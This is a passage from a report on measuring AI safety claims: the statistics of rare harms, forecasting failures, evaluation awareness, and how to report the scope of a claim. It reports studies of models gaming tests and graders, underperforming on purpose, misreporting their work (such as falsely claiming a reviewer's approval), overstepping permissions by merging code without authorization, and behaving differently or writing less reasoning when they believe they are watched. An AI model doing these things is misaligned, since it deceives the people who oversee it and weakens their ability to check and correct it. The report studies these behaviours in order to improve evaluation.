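These figures are approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. The company cannot estimate the correlation, *r*, from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. It has to take *r* from an earlier test that had failures, or assume a cautiously high value.

Clustering also widens the margin of error for other results. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22 percent wider. The effect was much larger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. A model that got one question right usually got the others for that rule right, with an average correlation of 0.9, so roughly 5,000 questions gave only about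 as much information as 130 independent ones. The margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to distinguish the three leading models, whose scores were within a point of one another.

Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

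### Rare harms

A test that finds no harmful answers becomes less informative as harmful answers become rarer. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, has a 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 percent, chance of finding none. Kaur calculates this probability for other rates.

| Harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts miss them | Prompts needed to reduce that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds of this rate |
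|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 |

The last column compares the stated rate with half that rate. If the model's true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 520 clean results is 59 percent, and if it is 1 in 2,000, the chance is 77 percent. A clean test therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 59/77, or 0.77, so someone who gave that rate a 50 percent probability before the test should now give it about 44 percent. The same test is much more useful for common harms. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

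Finding one harmful answer can be evidence for a higher or a lower rate, depending on which rates are being compared. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer in 520 raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 61 percent. But when the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a rate of 1 in 100 would give about five harmful answers in 520.

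The amount of evidence a company needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a test with no failures has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it fails on 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

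Comparing two models takes even more prompts than bounding the rate of one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1 percent harm rate, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version. With 520 prompts for each, the chance is 23 percent.

Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of any harm rate below about 1 in 72,000. A more skilled search can help. With the detection rates from the earlier example, 90 percent for bad models and 10 percent for good ones, a single clean campaign by a team of testers provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean fixed prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The campaign counts as one trial however many messages the testers send, because each message depends on the answers to earlier ones. For a second independent trial,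 the company has to start again with different testers.

### Failures that appear only at scale

A failure that testers will probably never see can still happen every day in deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces a harmful output once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. The model will produce one harmful output a day on average, but a test of 10,000 random queries would miss the problem 99 percent of the time.

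Larger tests can detect rarer failures, but they can still miss the rarest ones. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real responses for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They assumed that their search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. Researchers can be confident that a kind of misbehavior will occur that often if its expected count is about 20, which in this sample means a rate of about 1 in 35,000. The search therefore could not rule out anything rarer. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

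Their simulation also shows how large the errors can be when developers predict the rates of known problems. The researchers had each new model answer messages from earlier conversations, then compared the predicted rates with those in actual use. They made the predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and finalized those for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the actual rates. Most predictions for the three releases were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product.

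For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates barely changed. The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If a company's limit is 1 percent and it expects predictions to be off by up to a factor of five, it would want a predicted rate of 0.2 percent or less.

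Testers often take only one answer to each prompt, which makes deployment risk harder to estimate. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests. Repeated sampling also changed which models looked safer. Llama at first did no worse than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen had.

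### Making rare failures common enough to count

In importance sampling, testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then weight the results to correct for the difference. If they make a case 50 times as common in the test as in use, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent would take around 10 million answers with ordinary random sampling. Kim and colleagues ran a few tests to learn which values in a mathematics problem caused mistakes, then tested those values more often. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer answers for the same precision. They could also distinguish models that looked equally good. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9 percent accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. The method only works if the first tests turn up some failures,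 and the researchers left out problems where a model failed too rarely.

Angell and colleagues kept the questions the same but altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They collected answers from this unsafe version and weighted each one by how probable it was under the original model. The resulting estimates of how often the original model gives harmful answers matched those from ordinary sampling, but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Outsiders who can only send a model messages cannot use this method. The rate for one wording of a question may also be a poor guide to the rate for others, since ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

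The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose 10 percent of prompts lead to an unusually long answer, 10 percent of those lead to a very long one, and 10 percent of those lead to an almost endless one. The probability of an almost endless answer is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and testers can estimate each step from a modest sample. With as few as 200 tests, the researchers estimated how often models produced excessively long answers. But they generated the prompts artificially, and they warn that their results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. Estimating that would still require deployment weights.

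### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Their method uses how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure. They measure this as the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behavior. They convert *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and rank the prompts by it. For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of test prompts that score at least that high. They then extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

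Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the harmful behavior about 1.7 percent of the time, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly not have produced it at all.

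The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. In most of these experiments, they measured the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than its probability of giving any useful instructions.

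Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This would be false if attackers changed their approach after seeing how the model responds. They also assume that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. They checked this only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, and a model with billions of queries would require a longer extrapolation.

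Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine where the forecast errors come from. Some are due to chance, because the ten highest scores in a small test vary from one sample to the next. With Jones and colleagues' settings, chance tends to make forecasts too high, which may explain why fewer than half were too low. The line can also bend, which may make forecasts too high or too low.

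The most dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum made 0.32 percent of prompts much more effective attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was too low. A forecast from the company's 1,000 cases would also be too low, because none of them was a vaguely described emergency.

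Forecasts were also too low in a more natural setting. Schwarzer and Niekum used real prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also made the worst failures less likely. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Such training can also teach a model to lower its risk score without becoming safer. For example, if the score covers only the first word of an answer, the model can learn to reveal a secret later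 in the answer. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in its training.

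## Checking that the model behaves the same in tests and in use

The symptom-advice company could match its test to the tasks, users and difficulty found in deployment and still get a misleading result, because the assistant may behave differently when it detects a test. For example, it might tell a fictional patient to go to hospital when the prompt suggests that doctors will grade the answer, then tell a real patient with the same symptoms to wait. To check for this, the company has to compare the assistant's behavior in tests and in use.

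### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. PCAST noted that researchers had established this in many fields, including fingerprint analysis. It therefore favored blind proficiency tests, in which a laboratory slips samples with known answers into ordinary casework. Officials test airport security in a similar way, sending weapons through checkpoints in luggage to see how often screeners find them. PCAST hoped that large laboratories would widely use blind tests within five years, but did not require them because nobody had yet designed and evaluated the procedures.

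The Houston Forensic Science Center had begun its own program in 2015. Its quality staff make up cases and submit them as if they were real evidence. They first had to study how evidence normally reaches each department, since an unusual form or package could reveal that a case was a test. The center submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018, and analysts recognized 51 of them as tests, about one in 20 (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). In a later study of 376 fingerprints from 144 blind cases, Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) found no false matches, though examiners made other kinds of error.

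AI evaluators want their tests to be as hard to recognize as those used by Houston's forensic laboratory. They can also give a model the same case twice, once with a sign that it is a test and once without. A laboratory can't do this with an examiner, who would remember the case.

### How researchers measure awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. To detect this, researchers can ask the model whether a conversation looks like a test. They can also count how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Or they can record the numbers inside the network while it reads known tests and known real conversations, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart.

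These methods can produce very different results. A model may be able to identify a test when asked but never consider whether it is being tested while it works. It may also recognize a test without writing that down. A probe might detect this unwritten recognition, but it might also respond to features that are merely common in tests, such as formal wording.

Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations with ordinary tests, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each conversation and searched the written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work.

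| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed with the model | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
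| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The model identified nearly every ordinary test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The symptom-advice company can run the same check cheaply by mixing 200 pilot conversations with 200 test cases, asking a model which are tests, and reading the reasons it gives.

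A model can become more aware of being tested without anyone training it to. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stage of training meant to improve the abilities of the o3 model. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training contained no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

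Newer models vary widely in how often they refer to being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the tests differed and a model that considers whether it is in an evaluation may not conclude that it is.

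Uuk and colleagues were more skeptical, rating it "weakly implausible" that systems up to mid-2025 had situational awareness, a broader property that includes knowledge of oneself. The best study they reviewed was evidence against it, and the studies in favor could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorized text. But more generous scoring could have changed the rating to "weakly plausible", and models have changed a lot since then.

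### Noticing a test and acting differently

A high rate of test awareness does not show that a model behaves differently in tests. In one scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 reasoned increasingly about oversight during training but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. In another, where the model had a reason to falsify a log, metagaming (reasoning about the test or oversight) fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples between late training and release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

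To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, researchers have to alter what the model believes while keeping the task the same. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described such experiments on o3 in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Removing this awareness from the model's reasoning made covert misbehavior more common, and adding awareness made it less common.

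A single sentence saying that a task is a test can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. On peralice's full set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, and peralice suspects that it exploits such weaknesses about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Its low cheating rate on the traps may therefore come partly from recognizing them.

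Other models behave worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation.

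The symptom-advice assistant could make a similar mistake. If it treats a test case as a medical exam question, it may focus on naming the disease and not tell the patient where to go for care. The company would then overestimate how often real patients get dangerous advice.

Plainly telling the model that it was being tested did not change its behavior. This is good evidence that the model behaves the same in tests and in use only if it was unsure beforehand whether it was being tested. If it had already recognized the test, the announcement added no information.

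A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort a test of what it can do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized that it was taking a web-search test and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way is a poor measure of how well the model searches.

A model might instead underperform on purpose, which would make a dangerous ability look absent. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when prompted, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). OpenAI tested a case between the two, a scenario that gave o3 a reason to score badly without instructing it to, and recorded misbehavior in 10.8 percent of samples. If a model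 could realistically be underperforming, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, but a high score is as informative as before.

### When the reasoning shows less

Many of these measurements depend on models writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

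One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in real use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that they were being monitored.

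Noticing a test probably takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a capable model could do it without writing anything. Counts of written awareness are therefore best read as minimums. The drop from 43 to 16 percent between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the newer model suspects tests less often or writes about its suspicions less often. The very low rates in real use may also be underestimates.

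Evaluators do not need the model's written reasoning to use probes, compare its behavior, or ask a separate copy of the model to classify the conversation, although they do have to trust the copy's answer. They should therefore rely more on whether behavior changes and less on whether the model mentions a test.

Without visible reasoning, graders may also miss misbehavior, since deception can be hard to see in the final answer. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders, the average error of their forecasts for misaligned behavior grew from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but the effect could be larger for a model that hides its intentions well.

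### Making tests more realistic

The most obvious remedy is to remove the cues that reveal a test. Ivanov created a set of alignment tests called LURE and reports making them indistinguishable from real production data. Ivanov doesn't mind if models also come to suspect a test during real use, as long as they cannot tell tests from real use.

For the symptom-advice company, this means rewriting the doctors' cases in the style of pilot messages, with spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and questions asked midway through a conversation about something else. Measuring how closely test prompts resemble real traffic can help find the cases that stand out. Rewriting takes time but needs little private data, and it can cover emergencies too rare to appear in the pilot. However, a single remaining cue may let a model recognize the whole set as a test. A newer model may also detect cues that an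 older one missed, so the company should repeat the sorting check with each new version.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid most cues that a model is being tested by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did for its forecasts of misbehavior. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described the method in December 2025, and a larger study followed in 2026.

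All three measures of awareness in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Replaying conversations also predicted changes in behavior better than prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among types of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least half, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the chosen prompts.

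Replay is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of calls to outside tools in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the second model lacked this extra information and 49.5 percent of the time when the second model had all of it, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing.

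This test used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees, a number few outside evaluators could match. Outsiders can replay public conversations from WildChat, but predictions of ChatGPT's behavior from these were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replay also requires people's private conversations, and removing names may not be enough to protect medical messages, which can identify someone through an unusual illness or a family history. The symptom-advice company would therefore need its users' permission and tight control over who sees the data.

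Replaying a conversation keeps the user's messages fixed, so it cannot show what the user would have done after a different reply. It also cannot show how people will use a feature that did not exist when the conversation took place.

### Suppressing the model's sense of being tested

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try to make it less aware that it is being tested, without changing the test. They calculate the average difference between its internal activity on tests and in real conversations, then subtract some of that difference from its activity while it works on a test. If the model misbehaves more, its awareness of being tested may have been reducing misbehavior.

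Anthropic tried a form of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehavior became more common in some tests. But subtracting something from a model's internal activity can also damage the model, and that damage alone may cause misbehavior. In a forum discussion, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one participant proposed a controlled experiment to separate the two effects. Another replied that the side effects might be hard to measure, and that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment tests with the suppression applied.

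If subtracting the pattern doesn't change the model's behavior, the researchers may have chosen the wrong pattern. If misbehavior rises, a sensible control is to subtract a random pattern of the same size and see whether misbehavior rises by as much. The symptom-advice company should also check that the altered assistant can still recognize a clearly described heart attack. The method needs no users' messages beyond those used to find the pattern, but it needs the model's weights, which a company that rents its model from a developer will not have.

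### Sampling live use

The most direct evidence comes from real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from Zhang's organization, Transluce. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each occurred in about 2 percent of sessions. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

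A rate of 2 percent is about 170 sessions, enough to study in detail. But these were real users' projects, so the harm had already happened. The symptom-advice company would also have to follow up with patients to learn which emergencies the assistant missed. It can do this on a small scale during the supervised pilot and continue after release as part of its monitoring.

The four methods complement one another:

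| Method | What it can show | Privacy and effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic scenarios | Behavior in rare or dangerous situations | Little private data; much writing and checking | A remaining cue may reveal the test |
| Replayed conversations | How often a new model misbehaves in familiar situations | Needs private logs; hard to set up for agents | Misses new uses and very rare harms |
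| Suppressed awareness | Whether awareness is affecting the results | Little private data; needs access to the model's internals | May damage the model or suppress the wrong thing |
| Live sampling | Behavior with actual users | Needs private logs and expert review | Harm may occur before anyone finds it |

### Whether test results are still usable

Pessimists think that models' awareness of being tested undermines safety tests just when they matter most. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In the earlier example, a pass divided the odds of a problem by 9 because the evaluation caught 90 percent of bad models. If bad models recognize the test 80 percent of the time and then behave well, the evaluation catches only 18 percent of them. A pass then divides the odds by about 1.1, which lowers a 50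 percent probability of a problem to 48 percent. The company's positive control would reveal this only if it also behaved well when it recognized a test.

The online essay *Deployment Awareness* argues more optimistically that a model that recognizes most tests may still miss some. If it recognizes 99 percent of them, a set of 1,000 scenarios contains about ten in which it behaves as it would in real use. If it misbehaves a tenth of the time in such scenarios, testers have a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. But when OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify about 10,000 runs of scheming tests, it failed to recognize only about one as a test. The argument therefore works only if testers first make their scenarios much harder to recognize.

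Evaluators can often measure the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen found such a gap, but in the opposite direction from the one most people feared. An evaluator who knows the gap's size and direction can allow for it. However, the correction may not carry over to the next model, since one added sentence had almost no effect on Fable 5.1 but a large effect on the next version, Fable 5.2.

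Suppose the symptom-advice assistant mentioned a test in its reasoning in 400 of its 1,000 test cases, and all six dangerous answers came from the other 600. Its failure rate in those 600 cases would be 1 percent, compared with 0.6 percent overall, before the company reweights the results to match real use. If awareness made no difference, all six failures would fall among the 600 about 5 percent of the time (0.6⁶), so the pattern could be due to chance. The cases that looked like tests may also have been easier, and the assistant may have recognized others as tests without mentioning it.

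The company can check whether the assistant behaves differently in tests by running the same cases with and without a sentence that identifies them as a test. It should use the kinds of case that fail most often, because when failures are few, a drop from six to three could easily be chance. If the sentence makes dangerous advice less common, the company should not use good results on cases recognizable as tests to show that it meets its 1 percent limit. If the sentence makes no difference, the assistant may have recognized the cases as tests without it, so the company still needs to replay pilot conversations in which doctors later established what was wrong with the patient.

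## Reporting the scope, judging it and withdrawing it

The symptom-advice company now has results for most of its traffic, but it doubts some of them and has none for vaguely described emergencies. A reader who sees only "six dangerous answers in 1,000 cases" would not know this, so the company should publish a scope statement that lists the evidence for each stratum of the deployment and assigns each stratum a status.

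A stratum counts as tested if the evaluators ran enough cases from it, with known outcomes, to put an upper limit on its failure rate. It counts as supported by a linking assumption if such an assumption connects it to a tested stratum, and as untested otherwise.

Suppose that all 20 of the company's cases in the other-languages stratum were in Portuguese. That stratum makes up 12 percent of use, 8 percent in Portuguese and 4 percent in Spanish. The company described ten illnesses to the assistant in both languages, and the advice matched each time. This is some evidence that the Portuguese results apply to Spanish, though it is weak, since the advice could still differ for up to 26 percent of illnesses.

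| Stratum | Share of use | Status | Evidence | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions in English | 60% | Tested | 3 failures in 900 | 0.86% |
| Long conversations in English | 25% | Tested | 2 failures in 80 | 7.7% |
| Portuguese | 8% | Tested | 1 failure in 20 | 21.6% |
| Spanish | 4% | Linking assumption | Same advice as in Portuguese for ten illnesses | 21.6%, if Spanish is no worse than Portuguese |
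| Vaguely described emergencies | 3% | Untested | None | No limit |

The company could put this into words as follows:

> The company tested version 1.0 of the assistant, with its released instructions and filters, on 1,000 typed cases. It has not shown that the assistant keeps dangerous advice within the 1 percent limit. It estimates a rate between 1.4 and 4.4 percent, assuming that advice in Spanish is as safe as advice in Portuguese. It has no results for spoken descriptions or for vaguely described emergencies, which it expects to make up 3 percent of conversations. The assistant mentioned a test in its reasoning in 400 cases, so it may behave differently with patients. This statement no longer applies if the company changes the model, instructions, filters or app.

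Without the assumption about Spanish, the range would be 1.2 to 8.2 percent, so a reader who doubts the assumption can see how much it affects the range.

The 0.86 percent for short English questions is below the company's limit, but advertising it alone would be misleading. That stratum excludes vaguely described emergencies, which the app cannot exclude because nobody can recognize them in advance. If all of them arrived as short English questions, they would make up nearly 5 percent of such messages, and the failure rate could be as high as 5.6 percent.

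PCAST objected to similar overstatement in court. It wanted judges to bar experts from calling an error rate "negligible" or "vanishingly small". It also wanted juries to hear when an examiner had passed only tests they knew were tests, because such tests probably overestimate accuracy. Kaur applies the same standard to AI. A laboratory that gets no harmful answers from 520 prompts, when the suspected rate is 1 in 10,000, may claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 174, and it should publish that limit alongside the result.

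### Two reporting templates

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would standardize what evaluators publish. Reuel and colleagues based Evaluation Cards on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. The cards combine existing records, and evaluators can leave fields blank. Kaur's template has 22 fields, which evaluators fill in for each model and each category of harm.

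| What a reader wants to know | Evaluation Cards | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Which test produced the score | Benchmark family, benchmark, subset and scoring rule | Harm category and testing procedure |
| Whether others could repeat it | Prompt template, randomness setting, length limit and similar settings | Testing procedure |
| Who ran it | The developer, an outsider or both | No field |
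| How precise it is | Scores, and differences between runs and between organizations | Numbers of cases and failures, with confidence limits that allow for related prompts |
| Whether it would catch a bad model | No specific field | Detection rates for bad and acceptable models |
| Whether it resembles actual use | Validity and context, under "design" | Distance between the test prompts and each kind of traffic |
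| What the result supports | No specific field | The strongest claim that the design allows |

Kaur's template is better for judging how much evidence a clean result provides, but Evaluation Cards are better for tracing a number to its source. For example, a reader can trace a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to one subset of a benchmark called MATH-500, as run by one organization.

Current reports fall far short of both. Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 100,000 published results. In 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported results. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time. Kaur looked at nine safety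 disclosures from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and cases.

Neither template has a main field for the share of use in each stratum. Kaur's distance measure can show that a test differs from deployment, but not how much the difference would change the failure rate. The company should therefore attach its scope table to whichever template it uses.

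It should also explain every blank. Biologists who use a technique called digital PCR have a checklist on which they state, for each item, where readers can find the information or why they left it out. Butler and colleagues recommend this checklist as a model for forensic DNA. Without the reason, readers cannot tell whether a check was irrelevant or nobody did it.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can save time by first asking about problems that would make later answers irrelevant. For example, if the evaluation tested the wrong version of a product, there is little point in checking the confidence limits.

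| Question | Worrying answer | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which version, users, failures and limit does the claim cover? | One or more is missing | A narrower, more specific claim |
| 2. Did the evaluators test the released product? | They tested the model without its instructions, tools or filters | A claim about the bare model only, or a random sample of cases rerun through the product |
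| 3. How often does the test catch a model that has the problem? | Nobody knows | More tests, using a positive control |
| 4. What share of use is untested? | More than the permitted failure rate | More tests in those strata, or a product that stays out of them |
| 5. Why should results hold in strata with no tests? | Nobody has checked the reason | Treat those strata as untested and return to question 4 |
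| 6. Does the claim survive the upper confidence limits and the least favorable deployment weights? | It holds only for the best estimates | More tests if the limits are wide; restricted deployment if the observed rates are too high |
| 7. Does the model behave the same when it does not suspect a test? | It behaves worse, or nobody has looked | A claim based on replayed or live conversations |
| 8. Who would notice a failure after release? | Only the person it harmed | A supervised release until audits are in place |

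The company's claim fails at question 4, because 3 percent of use is untested and the limit is 1 percent. The reviewer should still go on to question 6. The tested strata alone put the estimate above the limit, so testing emergencies will not be enough.

On the company's best estimates, if it stops answering in Portuguese and Spanish, known failures fall to 0.94 percent of the remaining conversations, and the assistant can meet the limit only if it mishandles fewer than 2 percent of vaguely described emergencies. If the company also transfers long conversations to a nurse, that threshold rises to about 14 percent, provided users don't just start a new conversation. The company still has to test emergencies, but the second restriction makes it much more likely to pass.

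Narrowing the safety claim does not protect users unless the product changes too. A claim that covers only English is accurate, but a Portuguese speaker who can still use the app faces the same risk as before.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot reach a verdict because the company has withheld logs or never collected them. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be an accepted finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. They also want reports to separate planned tests from exploratory ones and to record unresolved disagreements with the company.

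### Checking the claim after release

User complaints leave out every failure that nobody noticed, so they are incomplete evidence even for a company with millions of users. The FBI expert's figure of one error in 11 million cases left out unnoticed failures too.

The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = conversations × failure rate × share of failures that users report

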